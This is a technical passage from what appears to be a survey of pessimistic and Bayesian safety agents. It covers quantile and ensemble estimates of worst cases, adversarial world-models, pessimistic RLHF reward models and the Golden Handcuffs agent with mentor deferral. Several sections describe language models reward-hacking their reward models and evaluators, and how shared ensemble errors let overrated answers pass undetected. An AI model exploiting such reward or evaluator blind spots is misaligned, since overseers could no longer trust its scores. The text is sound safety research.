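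A theorem supports the experiments. For any discount factor above 1/2, there are a dataset, a set of models and a posterior for which the Bayesian policy beats the worst-case policy in the true environment by a stated margin, with positive probability. The proof uses a pair of slot machines designed for the purpose, so it doesn't show that such cases are common.

The theorem's measures of coverage help explain why the two sides differ. Each is the ratio of a model's error where the policy goes to its error on the data. The robust measure takes the worst ratio of any model, while the Bayesian measure averages the errors over the posterior before taking the ratio. Suppose a model with weight $\varepsilon$ matches the truth on all the data but is wrong about some other place that the policy visits. Its ratio is a positive number divided by zero, so the robust measure is infinite however small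 $\varepsilon$ is. The Bayesian measure stays finite if the other models have finite ratios and are at least slightly wrong on the data. The copies in the precedent theorem are models of this kind. The Bayesian agent gains its advantage by giving them little weight, which Cohen and Hutter's agent avoids doing in order to stay safe.

### Mixing the average and the worst case

A designer can also choose something between the two. Lin, Wang and Zheng (2026), in *Regularized Offline Policy Optimization with Posterior Hybrid Bayesian Belief*, average over only the more pessimistic models. Their method, PhyB, first trains a large pool of models. It then draws $N = 10$ of them and, for each state and action, keeps the $k = 5$ that predict the lowest value $q_i$ for what comes next. It averages these five with weights

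$$\alpha_i\ \propto\ e^{-q_i/\lambda}$$

so that worse predictions count for more. Suppose the ten predictions are 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. Their average is 0.68 and their minimum is 0.2. With $\lambda = 0.33$, the standard setting, PhyB gives 0.39. Raising $k$ makes the agent less pessimistic, and raising $N$ makes it more so on average, because more draws are likely to include some worse predictions.

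Lin and colleagues call the result a posterior belief because the predictions depend on the data. But the weights depend on how bad each model's prediction is, whereas Bayes' rule would weight the models by how well they fit the data. PhyB is closer to the adversary that is penalized for changing the model, which leads to the same exponential formula.

The theory gives only a weak guarantee against overestimating the return. Lin and colleagues describe PhyB's value as a strict lower bound on the true return if the true model is certain to be among those drawn, but their theorem allows the value to exceed the true return by $\lambda\gamma\log k/(1-\gamma)$ on average. With the standard settings, a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, this allowed excess is about 53, while the highest possible return is 100. In their experiments on a simulated running robot, the estimate stayed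 below the true return.

PhyB averaged 91.0 on 18 D4RL datasets, against 88.2 for the next best method, and scored best on 12 of them. On the 12 datasets that NEUBAY also used, PhyB's average works out at 81.7, against 80.1 for NEUBAY. PhyB used the same settings for every dataset, so its result is more relevant to cases where nobody can tune a policy by testing it. Its training time grows in proportion to $N$.

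Averaging models seems to work better than picking one. When Lin and colleagues replaced the weighted average with one of the five pessimistic models, the score on the two-legged walker's medium-quality dataset fell from 95.5 to 81.3. They also report that more pessimism is needed when the data are worse, which seems to contradict Ni and colleagues' finding that heavy penalties hurt most on low-quality data. Their evidence is weak, because making PhyB more pessimistic changed the scores by only a few percent, raising some and lowering others. On three good-quality datasets, less pessimism clearly helped.

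### Familiar steps and unprecedented events

In a finite environment with recurring states, a strict offline pessimist has some protection against doing unprecedented things, because in each state it avoids any action that doesn't appear in the data for that state.

The protection is much weaker against events that depend on history. Suppose the records show thousands of occasions on which operators ran a pump for an hour, and the state includes the pump's speed and temperature but not how long it has been running. An agent that runs the pump for a week takes only familiar actions in familiar states, at least until the pump fails. It incurs almost no penalty, and its learned models probably all predict that the next minute will be like the last. NEUBAY has the same limitation because its world-models predict the next step from only the current state and action, even though its policy uses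 the history.

The guarantees also concern average return. If returns lie between 0 and 1, a policy certified to be within 0.01 of a good comparison policy may still have a 1% chance of losing everything. The robot benchmarks measure average return too, and a simulated robot that falls over starts again in the next episode. High scores there are good evidence that penalties and averages over a few models are practical ways to handle scarce data, but they are little evidence about the risk of an irreversible event that has never happened.

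A designer who thought of the pump could add its running time to the state, and the pessimist would then avoid running it for longer than anyone had before. But to cover events nobody has thought of, the state would have to contain the entire history, which would make $C_\pi$ infinite for almost any policy that runs longer than the recorded episodes. Strict pessimism would then give every action the same worst-case value, and an offline agent has no mentor to ask instead.

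## Estimating the worst case with quantiles, ensembles and adversaries

The offline methods in the previous section use small samples of models. NEUBAY trains 100 networks, and PhyB draws ten models at a time. Samples this small can estimate an average well, but they don't always estimate a minimum well.

Suppose a plan has a value between 0 and 1 under every model. An agent draws $n$ models from its posterior and averages the plan's values under them. By Hoeffding's inequality, this average is within $\sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$ of the posterior average at least 95% of the time. For an error of 0.05, 738 draws are enough, whether the posterior covers a thousand models or $10^{100}$. Missing a model with a weight of one in a million also matters little, because it can change the average by at most a millionth.

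The same model can determine the minimum, but it appears among ten draws only about once in 100,000 attempts. The agent needs about 3 million draws for a 95% chance of seeing it. The copy in the 50-bit example has a weight of about $4 \times 10^{-16}$, so the agent needs about $7 \times 10^{15}$ draws for the same chance, which would take more than 200 years at a million draws per second. The lowest value in a sample can't be below the true minimum, so an agent that misses the worst-case model overrates its plans.

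### Low quantiles in place of the minimum

A low quantile is easier to estimate from samples than the worst case. The 5% quantile of a plan's value is the smallest number $v$ such that the plan's value is at most $v$ with posterior probability at least 5%. If 59 models are drawn independently from the posterior, there is at least a 95% chance that the plan's value under one or more of them is at or below this quantile, however many models there are.

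Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic value is never higher than the quantile at level $1-\beta$, but it can be much lower. It is the lowest value in a set of models that has more than β of the posterior. The models at or below the quantile have at least $1-\beta$. Together that is more than 1, so at least one model belongs to both groups. With ten equally probable models and β = 0.75, their agent considers eight models, and the pessimistic value is 0 if any of them predicts a disaster. The 25% quantile is the third-lowest of the ten values, so it is 0 only if at least three models predict a disaster.

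The safety argument still works with the quantile. If the copy for an unprecedented event has a weight above $1-\beta$, every plan that begins by causing the event has value 0 under at least that share of the posterior, so its quantile is 0. The precedent theorem therefore gives the same protection to an agent that ranks plans by the exact quantile and asks the mentor when the best quantile is 0. But using the quantile reduces the compute needed only for moderate pessimism, not for extreme pessimism. In the 50-bit example, the level required for this protection is still about $4 \times 10^{-18}$, and estimating a quantile that low takes around $7 \times 10^{17}$ draws.

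A program can learn a quantile without storing the samples. In quantile regression, it keeps an estimate $q$ of the quantile at level $\tau$ and adjusts it after each sample $y$:

$$q \leftarrow q + \eta\,\tau \ \text{ if } y > q, \qquad q \leftarrow q - \eta\,(1-\tau) \ \text{ if } y < q$$

where $\eta$ is a small step size. For $\tau = 0.05$, the estimate goes up by $0.05\,\eta$ or down by $0.95\,\eta$. These movements balance when 5% of the samples are below $q$.

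The meaning of a quantile depends on what the agent samples. If the samples are single payoffs, the quantile reflects chance within a model, so a fair coin that pays 1 for heads has a 5% quantile of 0 however well the agent knows the coin. When the agent instead samples expected payoffs under models drawn from the posterior, the quantile measures epistemic uncertainty and rises as the agent learns. After 500 heads in 1,000 tosses, the 5% quantile is about 0.47.

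*Value-Distributional Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luis, Bottero and colleagues, 2023) uses quantile regression on this second kind of sample. Its algorithm, Epistemic Quantile-Regression, learns quantiles of each state's value from the quantiles of the states that may follow, with an ensemble of neural networks as the posterior. The direct method would instead repeatedly draw a complete model and compute the policy's value in it. A designer can then train a policy to maximise the average, a low quantile or another smooth function of the learned distribution. In simulated control tasks, the algorithm did better than several other methods, including one with an ensemble of value networks.

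Their theory assumes that uncertainty about one state and action is independent of uncertainty about every other, and that the agent never visits a state twice. Without these assumptions, the chance of reaching a state may be correlated with the value of being there. Suppose a plan has ten steps, and the uncertainty about each step's expected reward is Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the 5% quantile of the total is 0.52 below its average. If one hidden fact causes all ten errors, the quantile is 1.64 below the average, so an agent that wrongly assumes independence is too confident. The copies are an extreme case of a shared cause, because one event removes every later reward.

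### A pessimistic agent built from a table

j-bernardi, in *Pessimistic Agents*, a project on the code-sharing site GitHub, tries to turn Cohen and Hutter's agent into a working program. The project replaces the posterior over world-models and mentor-models with a distribution over Q-values. A Q-value is the expected discounted reward of taking an action in a given state and acting well afterward. The distribution represents epistemic uncertainty, and the agent uses a low quantile of it in place of the minimum over models. It can still ask a mentor for help.

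Scoring actions by a low quantile makes an agent cautious about actions it hasn't tried. Suppose each payoff is 0 or 1 and the agent starts with a uniform prior over an action's success rate. The 5% quantile of that rate is 0.05 before any tries, 0.55 after four successes in four tries, and 0.97 after 100 in 100. An untried action therefore scores far below one that has often succeeded. Over many steps, an agent could take a low quantile of the immediate reward, add the discounted low quantile for the next state, and work backward. In the ten-step example, this gives a total 1.64 below the average even if the errors are independent, because the agent assumes bad luck at every step, much as if it planned for a new worst case each time.

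This design avoids most of the original agent's computation, because a table of Q-values doesn't need a list of programs, a search through futures or a separate value for each model. j-bernardi reports that the agent shows the expected behaviour and safety results, and lists a version for a finite number of states as finished. A neural-network version for continuous states is still in progress. Work on a faithful version, with explicit world-models and mentor-models in a small cliff environment, is on hold.

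j-bernardi describes pessimistic agents as guaranteed to outperform the mentor eventually. The theorem is weaker: Cohen and Hutter proved that the agent does at least as well as the mentor in the limit. The guarantee about unprecedented events also applies to their agent, whose models depend on the whole history. A table has the same gap as the offline methods: it can protect against an untried action in a recurring state, but not against an event that depends on the history, such as the pump's week-long run.

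### A faster way to measure uncertainty

Sampling is unnecessary if the posterior has a simple formula. For example, a Gaussian process gives a mean and a standard deviation at every point, which are enough to calculate any quantile. The usual method for Gaussian processes is slow because it inverts a matrix with an entry for every pair of the $n$ data points. Cohen's thesis presents a faster method that relies on a new kernel, a function that specifies how strongly the values at two points are related.

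Cohen, Daulton and Osborne (2022), in *Log-Linear-Time Gaussian Processes Using Binary Tree Kernels*, explain how the new kernel avoids this. They rescale each input to lie between 0 and 1, write it in binary, and put the digits of all the inputs in a fixed order. Each data point then corresponds to a path down a binary tree, and the relation between two points depends only on how many leading digits they share:

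$$k(x, x') = \sum_{i=1}^{q} w_i\,\big[\text{the first } i \text{ digits of } x \text{ and } x' \text{ agree}\big]$$

Here $q$ is the number of digits, and training chooses the weights $w_i$ and the order of the digits. With one input, 0.30 and 0.35 share their first three digits, 010. The points 0.49 and 0.51 are closer together but share no digits, so they count as unrelated.

The digits sort the data into groups, and each further digit splits the groups into smaller ones. The algorithm starts with the smallest groups and updates the inverse as it merges them, without writing out the full table. Fitting the data and predicting at $m$ new points takes time proportional to $(n+m)\log(n+m)$. For a million points, $n\log_2 n$ is about 20 million, while the usual method's $n^3$ is $10^{18}$.

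Cohen and colleagues compared the kernel with the popular but slower Matérn kernel and two fast approximations on 12 datasets. An ensemble of 20 trees gave the highest probability to the test data on six datasets and had the smallest error on five, including ties. The tree method was the fastest on three of the four largest datasets. On the largest, with 1.3 million records, it took about 2 hours, compared with 6 for the only fast approximation with a result there and an estimated 9.6 for the Matérn kernel. It was usually slower than the others on small datasets, and its accuracy varied. On one dataset of 373,000 records, it gave a typical test point only about a third as much probability density as the best competitor did.

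With this kernel, even the level in the 50-bit example takes no extra computation. In a Gaussian distribution, the quantile at level $4 \times 10^{-18}$ is 8.6 standard deviations below the mean, but this figure depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Under Student's t-distribution with five degrees of freedom, which looks similar near the middle but has fatter tails, the same quantile is about 3,700 standard deviations below. No dataset of realistic size could show which distribution is right that far out. The kernel makes pessimism at β = 0.95 or 0.99 more practical, but the formula for a Gaussian tail can't replace the models of specific disasters that the precedent theorem requires.

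### The minimum over a few networks

Many reinforcement learning algorithms already take a minimum, for a more modest purpose. They train two or more value networks on the same experience, and use the lowest estimate for the next action $a'$ when they compute the target for further training:

$$y = r + \gamma \min\{Q_1(s',a'),\, Q_2(s',a')\}$$

Pessimism counteracts an agent's tendency to choose actions whose values it has overestimated. In *Tactical Optimism and Pessimism for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Moskovitz, Parker-Holder and colleagues (2021) count pessimistic updates among the main reasons for improved results in continuous control, where the actions are quantities such as the forces on a robot's joints. They add that pessimism reduces exploration.

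If the networks were independent draws from the posterior, an average of $1/(N+1)$ of the posterior would lie below the lowest of $N$ estimates. Two networks correspond to a quantile of about 33%, and ten to about 9%. With Gaussian errors, the lowest estimate is on average 0.56 standard deviations below the mean for two networks and 1.54 for ten. The minimum over a small ensemble therefore acts much like a penalty for disagreement between the networks. To reach the level in the 50-bit example, an agent would need about $2.5 \times 10^{17}$ networks.

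Real networks are also less varied than independent draws, because they are trained on the same data and often have the same architecture. Some researchers add a different fixed random function to each network, which makes their predictions differ more where data are missing. This still doesn't make any of them predict that a particular event will end all reward.

Other methods use an ensemble without relying on its single lowest member. *Learning to be Cautious* represents uncertainty about the reward function with an ensemble and computes k-of-N policies, which means drawing $N$ reward functions and training the policy for the $k$ under which it does worst. The resulting agents were cautious in each of the test tasks without safety rules written for them. The method treats only the reward function as uncertain, so it avoids the harder problem of planning over different transition models.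 In *Safe But Not Sorry*, Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues (2026) use a safety critic, a network that predicts how much harm an action may lead to, and vary its caution according to its uncertainty. This cut safety violations by about 40%, and the agent earned at least as much reward as before. These results support moderate, targeted caution in tasks where researchers can define and count violations.

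### Reward models that make the same mistakes

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a network trained on human comparisons to predict which answers people prefer. A language model trained to get high scores may learn to produce answers that the reward model overrates, which is a form of reward hacking. A common defence is to use several reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists three ways to combine their scores: taking the average, taking the lowest, and giving less weight to answers on which the models disagree. It also notes that ensembles often require more computation for training or for scoring answers.

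*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why averaging helps. If the combined reward is close to the true reward on the original model's answers, improvements in the combined reward carry over to the true one. The paper also derives a rate at which an ensemble's average converges. But averaging can remove only errors that differ between the ensemble's models.

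Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much an ensemble gains when errors overlap. If $J$ models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$ and an average correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the average error is

$$\sigma^2\left(\frac1J + \frac{J-1}{J}\,\rho\right)$$

Ten models with a correlation of 0.5 are as good as 1.8 independent ones, and adding more models with the same correlation can never make the ensemble better than two independent ones.

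Searching for high scores makes this worse. Suppose a program generates $K$ answers and picks the one with the highest average score. For errors with roughly Gaussian tails and no constant bias, Afrin and Shihab bound the expected overestimate at $\sqrt{2v\ln K}$, where $v$ is the variance above. With 100 answers and ten independent models, the bound is 0.96 standard deviations of one model's error. If the models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the bound is 2.25 with 100 answers and 3.18 with 10,000.

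Taking the minimum doesn't remove shared errors either. Suppose an answer's true quality is 0.5, and five reward models all add 0.3 because the answer sounds confident. They also have individual errors of −0.1, −0.05, 0, 0.05 and 0.1. The average score is 0.8 and the lowest is 0.7, so even the minimum is 0.2 too high.

The models' disagreement does not reveal the shared error of 0.3, because it cancels when one compares their scores. Afrin and Shihab prove that internal scores alone can never reveal such an error, since raising the assumed true quality of each answer by some amount and lowering every model's assumed error by the same amount leaves all the scores unchanged. Detecting the error requires an outside measure of quality or some further assumption. If an outside judge is noisy, its own mistakes look like an error shared by the whole ensemble. Using two outside judges with independent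 errors can solve this.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) shows the problem in training. A language model solved school mathematics problems, and the model itself and three others from different developers evaluated its solutions. The reward was the average log-probability that the four evaluators gave to the answer "Yes" when asked about a solution. Accuracy improved at first, but with longer training it fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment used fairly small models and averaged their evaluations, so it doesn't settle how well taking the minimum would work, but it shows that using models from different developers may not be enough.

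A designer can also penalise unusual answers, even when the reward models agree. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) subtracts a penalty from the reward model's score before choosing among generated answers. The penalty should be small for typical answers and large for atypical ones, so that the reduced score stays below the true quality but close to it for good answers. This can catch an error that all the reward models share if the overrated answer looks unfamiliar, but not if it is written in a familiar style.

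### An adversary that looks for the bad model

An agent could search for a bad model instead of waiting to draw one, as Cohen suggested in the Alignment Forum post on Cohen and Hutter's agent. *Safety cases for Pessimism* turns this suggestion into a training procedure. As the agent acts and collects data, an adversary trains a world-model to predict low rewards for the agent, but its loss on the data may not be much higher than that of the best model. The loss can include a penalty for complexity. The agent then trains inside the adversary's world-model, and the two steps repeat. In symbols, the adversary approximates

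$$\min_\nu V_\nu^\pi \quad\text{subject to}\quad L(\nu) \le L_{\min} + \epsilon, \qquad L(\nu) = -\log_2 \nu(\text{data}) - \log_2 w(\nu)$$

where $w(\nu)$ is the model's prior weight, and a greater leeway $\epsilon$ makes the agent more pessimistic. With this loss, the adversary may use any model whose posterior weight is at least $2^{-\epsilon}$ times that of the best one.

The adversary is the most direct answer to the sampling problem. If the true model is the best one, the copy in the 50-bit example is allowed once the leeway reaches 50 bits. The adversary can find it without $10^{15}$ draws by following the gradient, the direction in which small changes to its model lower the agent's reward. It can also construct a model in response to each plan, so it doesn't need a list of every possible disaster.

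Cohen's main example is lying. If the training data always punish lies, the adversary can choose a model in which every lie leads to the lowest reward, including subtle lies that no human would detect. The agent can try such lies inside this model and learn that lying doesn't help it. Cohen argues that this avoids the usual problem of behaviour in unfamiliar situations, since the agent has already practised the new actions in the model. This is an advantage if the model extends the punishment to the lies the agent will think of.

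Cohen applies the same idea to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows. In the standard example, a system guards a diamond, and a thief may tamper with the camera. Training on human labels could produce a reporter that correctly reports whether the diamond is there, or one that predicts what a human would conclude from the video. Cohen proposes training many reporters and raising the alarm if any reports that the diamond is gone. This works if at least one reports the truth. If they all predict what a human would conclude, they share the same error, and taking the most pessimistic report doesn't help. Cohen alternatively proposes giving a single reporter a small penalty for reporting that the diamond is still there, which pushes it to search for a pessimistic account that fits the labels.

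It is hard to choose how much leeway to allow. Over a million observations, 50 bits is only 0.00005 bits per observation, and ordinary training of a neural network doesn't come that close to the best possible loss. A more practical leeway of 0.001 bits per observation adds up to 1,000 bits. Under a prior over programs, that is enough for the adversary to describe a world in which all reward ends at the next step, whatever the agent does. The agent would then always need its mentor. Cohen suggests collecting more data and also making bad models more complex, so that less pessimism is enough. The usual penalties on a network's complexity, such as a penalty for large weights, don't measure program length, so a disaster that takes 50 bits to describe in a program may be easy, hard or impossible for a given network to represent.

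The search can also fail undetected. If the adversary finds a bad model that meets the constraint, this proves that the plan's pessimistic value is low, but failing to find one doesn't prove that the value is high, because a better search might have succeeded. As with sampling, the error makes plans look too good. Learned adversaries also have no guarantee like the precedent theorem.

### A trained adversary for reward models

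The closest working example comes from Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*. Ebtekar and Cohen cite it as evidence that researchers can train pessimism into neural networks, although in a different context. RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training language models with a reward model. The adversary in this case is the reward model $r$, which solves

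$$\min_r\ \max_\pi\ \big[V_r(\pi) - V_r(\pi_{\text{ref}})\big] + \kappa\,L_D(r)$$

Here $V_r(\pi)$ is the average score that the reward model $r$ gives to policy $\pi$'s answers, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference policy, and $L_D$ measures how badly $r$ predicts the recorded human preferences. The reward model is chosen to lower the best policy's score relative to the reference while still fitting the data. A smaller $\kappa$ makes the reward model more pessimistic.

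Training two networks against each other is often unstable. Xu and colleagues avoid this by restricting the policy to picking the best of $n$ sampled answers. For any reward model, the best such policy picks the highest-scoring answer, so the inner maximisation needs no training. Their method, PET, starts with an ordinary reward model. In each round, it samples answers and lowers the scores of the highest-scoring ones relative to the reference answers, while keeping the reward model's predictions of human preferences accurate. The finished reward model is then used to train a separate language model.

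They tested PET on a text-summarising model with about a billion parameters. A larger language model judged how often its summaries were better than human-written ones. The usual training also penalises the model for moving away from its original behaviour, so they tried each reward model with and without this penalty.

| | With penalty | Without penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 40.2% | 7.2% |
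| Pessimistic reward model | 36.0% | 40.8% |

Without the penalty, the ordinary reward model led to severe reward hacking, and the pessimistic one prevented it. But the pessimistic model's best result was only slightly better than the ordinary model's best result with the penalty. On a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, PET scored 98.3 and the next best method scored 95.0.

Xu and colleagues also prove that the solution does nearly as well as any best-of-$n$ policy that the data cover, if the true reward function is in the class. The guarantee contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$ when scores lie between $-R$ and $R$. For $R = 5$ this factor is about 22,000, so the bound is too loose to explain the results with realistic amounts of data.

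The experiment gives some hope that learned pessimism extends beyond the answers used in training. PET samples only from the original model. The final model had moved very far from the original and probably gave many answers that were not in the fine-tuning data, but its summaries were still good. It is an open question whether this would hold with a much stronger model searching for high scores.

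A reward model is also a much easier adversary to train than a world-model. It scores one finished answer, so the adversary only has to lower that score. Cohen's adversary would have to construct a world-model that fits everything the agent has observed and in which a long plan fails at some later step. The agent would then have to plan in that world-model, and the adversary would have to search again whenever the plan changed.

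## Getting caution from expected value: the Golden Handcuffs agent

In April 2026, Ebtekar and Cohen proposed the Golden Handcuffs agent, which maximises ordinary expected value, as AIXI does, and is cautious without using an adversary or a minimum over models. Its caution comes from its prior, which includes world-models that predict a reward of −L, where L is a large number the designers choose, even though true rewards always lie between 0 and 1. An agent that has long received good rewards has a lot to lose, so it avoids new schemes that might plausibly lead to −L. If even its best plan has an expected value of −1 or less, a mentor acts instead.

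In the three-model example, the bold action earned 0 under model C, which had a weight of 0.1. Suppose C predicts −100 forever instead. The bold action's average falls from 0.88 to −9.12, so the agent rejects it. The agent inspects first, which still averages 0.89, while a max-min agent would take the cautious action. If C's weight fell to 0.0001, the bold action would average about 0.97 and the agent would take it, but a max-min agent would refuse it for as long as C stayed in its set.

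### The algorithm

The agent has AIXI's class of world-models, extended to include the reward −L, and one or more mentors that the designers trust. At each step $t$, unless a mentor is already in the middle of a scheduled period of control, the agent does the following:

1. With probability $t^{-1/3}$, it picks a mentor at random and gives it control for $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps.
2. Otherwise, it computes $V^*$, the highest expected value that any policy has under its posterior. If $V^* \le -1$, a mentor chooses the action.
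3. If $V^* > -1$, the agent takes the first action of the best policy, which Ebtekar and Cohen call the optimising policy.

The scheduled periods are for exploration. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough about its environment, and the threat of −L discourages exploration further. A mentor can show the agent what happens when someone competent tries other actions.

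The periods become rarer over time, but slowly. With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent starts a period on 1% of its free steps around step one million, and each lasts 230 steps, so mentors are in control about 70% of the time. That share falls to 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. A discount factor of 0.9 makes the periods a tenth as long and reduces the share at step one million to 19%.

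### Keeping up with the best mentor

Ebtekar and Cohen measure how far the agent's value falls short of the best mentor's at each step, counting it as zero when the agent is better. They prove that the expected sum of the squared shortfalls over the first $T$ steps grows no faster than $T^{2/3}\log T$. The expected average squared shortfall therefore goes to zero, roughly as fast as $T^{-1/3}$ or faster.

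The proof uses the fact that the optimising policy has the highest value under the agent's beliefs. The agent can therefore do much worse than a mentor only if it wrongly predicts the results of the mentor's policy or of its own. The scheduled periods test the first kind of prediction, and the agent's own actions test the second. If the true environment $\mu$ has prior weight $w_\mu$, the expected total squared error of a Bayesian mixture's predictions is at most $\ln(1/w_\mu)$, so the agent can't keep making large mistakes.

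This is more informative than the 2020 result, which holds only in the limit, but the constants are enormous. With one mentor, the bound includes the term

$$4(L+2)^2\, T^{2/3} \ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

Suppose $L$ is only 100 and the true environment takes 1,000 bits to describe. The bound then guarantees a typical (root-mean-square) shortfall of 0.1 only once $T$ exceeds $10^{28}$ steps. A real agent might learn much faster than the bound guarantees, but the theorem gives no reason to expect it to learn in a useful time.

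Like asymptotic optimality, this result gives no protection against traps, because it compares the agent with a mentor who takes over from the current situation. That protection has to come from the safety theorem.

### How often the mentor takes over for safety

The agent defers for safety only finitely many times in expectation, provided that the true environment is in its class and never gives a negative reward. For the best plan to have a value of −1 or less, the agent must give a probability of at least $1/L$, with later steps discounted, to a reward that is negative or missing. (A reward is missing if a model stops making predictions.) When the reward arrives and isn't negative, the models that predicted otherwise lose weight and the rest gain it. But the weight of the true environment can grow by a factor of at most $1/w_\mu$, because it can't exceed 1. This limits how much probability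 the agent can give, over its whole lifetime, to bad rewards that never come. Ebtekar and Cohen derive

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{number of safety deferrals}] \ \le\ \frac{L}{1-\gamma}\,\ln\frac{1}{w_\mu}$$

For $L = 100$, a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1,000-bit environment, this is about 6.9 million steps. For $L = 2^{40}$, about a trillion, it is $7.6 \times 10^{16}$ steps. At one decision per second, that would take 2.4 billion years, which is finite but longer than any machine will run.

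### Stopping complexity and the safety theorem

The safety theorem covers any event $E$ that some program can decide, meaning that for every history the program eventually answers whether $E$ has just happened. $K(E)$ is the length in bits of the shortest such program. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

$$L \ \ge\ 2^{K(E)+C}$$

for a constant $C$ that doesn't depend on the event or the history, then the optimising policy never causes $E$ until a mentor has done so.

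The proof uses a measure of novelty called stopping complexity. The stopping complexity $K_{\text{stop}}(h)$ of a history $h$ is the length of the shortest program that reads the agent's history one bit at a time from the beginning and halts exactly at the end of $h$, without reading any further. In the example of the pump that nobody has run for more than an hour, the moment when it completes a week has a low stopping complexity, because a short program can implement the rule "stop when the pump has run for a week". For an ordinary moment, there may be no shorter instruction than "stop at step 48,310,277".

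The stopping probability $M_{\text{stop}}(h)$ is the chance that a program made of random bits halts exactly at the end of $h$. It is at least $2^{-K_{\text{stop}}(h)}$, the chance of drawing the shortest such program. A program can halt only once, so the stopping probabilities along a single history add up to less than 1, which limits how many of its moments can be very novel.

A short fixed program $i$ can combine any program $p'$ that simulates an environment and fits the history so far with any program $q$ that halts at the present moment. It passes on the observations and rewards from $p'$ while feeding the history to $q$, and once $q$ halts, it gives a reward of −L forever. The combined program fits the past as well as $p'$ does. Summing over all such combinations shows that the agent must assign the outcome "−L from now on" a probability $P$ of at least $2^{-|i|} M_{\text{stop}}(h)$,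 where $|i|$ is the length of $i$ in bits.

The rest is arithmetic. If the outcome happens, the value is −L, and if it doesn't, the value is at most 1. So

$$V^* \ \le\ 1\cdot(1-P) + (-L)\cdot P \ =\ 1-(L+1)P$$

which is −1 or less as soon as

$$P \ \ge\ \frac{2}{L+1}$$

The same calculation applies to a history that ends with an action the agent is considering. If the action would complete a sufficiently novel event, its value is −1 or less. The optimising policy acts only when its best action has a value above −1, so it never takes such an action. The constant $C$ covers the length of $i$ and other fixed programming overhead.

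Repeated events become less novel, because the program also has to specify which occurrence to stop at. The optimising policy can cause $E$ for the $n$th time only if

$$n\log^2(n+1) \ >\ \frac{L}{2^{K(E)+C}}$$

For example, if L is 1,000 times the minimum for $E$, the event must have happened at least 36 times before the optimising policy can cause it.

The agent also responds to novel events that it didn't cause. If a simple catastrophic event has just happened for the first time, the value of every plan is at most −1 and a mentor takes over immediately. The mentor can then take precautions, including shutting the agent down.

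As with the 2020 agent, the event can be "an action that no mentor would ever take". If the mentors are short programs, this event has a short program too, and a large enough L rules out all such actions. Ebtekar and Cohen relate this to the central result of *RL, but don’t do anything I wouldn’t do* (2024), which concerns agents that seek reward while staying close to a Bayesian imitation of a trusted policy. In a new situation, the imitator must give some probability to actions that the trusted policy would never take, because it doesn't know enough to rule them out, and the agent can exploit this. For the Golden Handcuffs agent, however, uncertainty about new situations makes new actions look worse. But ruling out the actions that no mentor would take requires an L of more than $10^{301}$ even for a mentor that takes only 1,000 bits to describe, and a description of a human mentor would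 be far longer.

### What changed since 2020

The 2020 agent's protection holds with a probability that depends on β and on the prior weight of the true environment. The new theorem has no failure probability and doesn't involve that weight. The 2020 proof depended on a single copy of the true environment, which could drop out of the agent's set. In the new proof, every model that fits the history has its own copies, so it doesn't matter which model is true. The safety theorem holds even if the true environment isn't in the agent's class, but the results on performance and deferrals require it to be.

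This somewhat reduces the required precision. In the 50-bit example, the 2020 agent had to track models with weights near $4 \times 10^{-18}$. If $K(E)+C$ is also 50, the Golden Handcuffs agent has to account for a probability of about $1.8 \times 10^{-15}$, which is 400 times larger. The advantage grows if the true environment starts with a much smaller weight.

Averaging over models also removes several difficulties that came from taking the minimum. The agent doesn't have to choose between keeping one worst model and picking a new one at every step, and it has no reason to abandon its plan when it recalculates. Randomising no longer gets around the safety rule either, because a mixture of actions never has a higher expected value than the best action in it.

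Two weaknesses of the 2020 agent remain. The theorem covers only the action that completes an event, and the agent may have to wait a long time before acting, because reaching step $n$ is itself a new event. Every history of length $n$ has a stopping complexity of at most about $K(n)$, the length of the shortest program for the number $n$. Suppose the fixed overhead is 15 bits and encoding $n$ takes $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits. With $L = 2^{40}$, a mentor must then act at every step up to about 118,000, which is 33 hours at one decision per second. This seems acceptable, but with $L = 2^{100}$ the wait is about $7 \times 10^{21}$ steps.

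### Does this make pessimism tractable?

The Golden Handcuffs agent clearly removes the third of the four computational demands, minimising over models. In principle, a designer could therefore use any approximation of Bayesian planning, such as tree search or a network trained on many tasks. The agent must still compute the posterior and look ahead.

The fourth computational cost, keeping track of very improbable models, also applies here in a different form. Ebtekar and Cohen don't calculate how hard their agent would be to approximate, but we can estimate this from the formulas above. With rewards as low as $-L$, dropping models with a total weight of $\delta$ can change a plan's value by up to $(L+1)\delta$ instead of $\delta$. For $L = 2^{40}$, the agent can drop models with a total weight of only about $9 \times 10^{-15}$ if its values must be accurate to within 0.01.

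Sampling has the same problem. Suppose a plan at the threshold gets −L forever with probability $2/(L+1)$ and has a value of 1 otherwise. A planner that averages the plan's value over models drawn from the posterior needs about $8(L+1)$ draws to reach a standard error of 0.5, which is barely enough to tell −1 from 0.

| L | Largest K(E) + C covered | Probability that calls the mentor | Draws needed |
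|---|---|---|---|
| $2^7$ | 7 bits | 1.6% | 1,000 |
| $2^{20}$ | 20 bits | $1.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | 8.4 million |
| $2^{40}$ | 40 bits | $1.8 \times 10^{-12}$ | $8.8 \times 10^{12}$ |
| $2^{100}$ | 100 bits | $1.6 \times 10^{-30}$ | $10^{31}$ |

At a million draws per second, the 40-bit case takes about 100 days per plan. Even that is optimistic, because the constant $C$ might use up much of the 40 bits. A planner that takes too few draws will usually sample no disasters, estimate the value at 1, and act, so the error is again in the dangerous direction.

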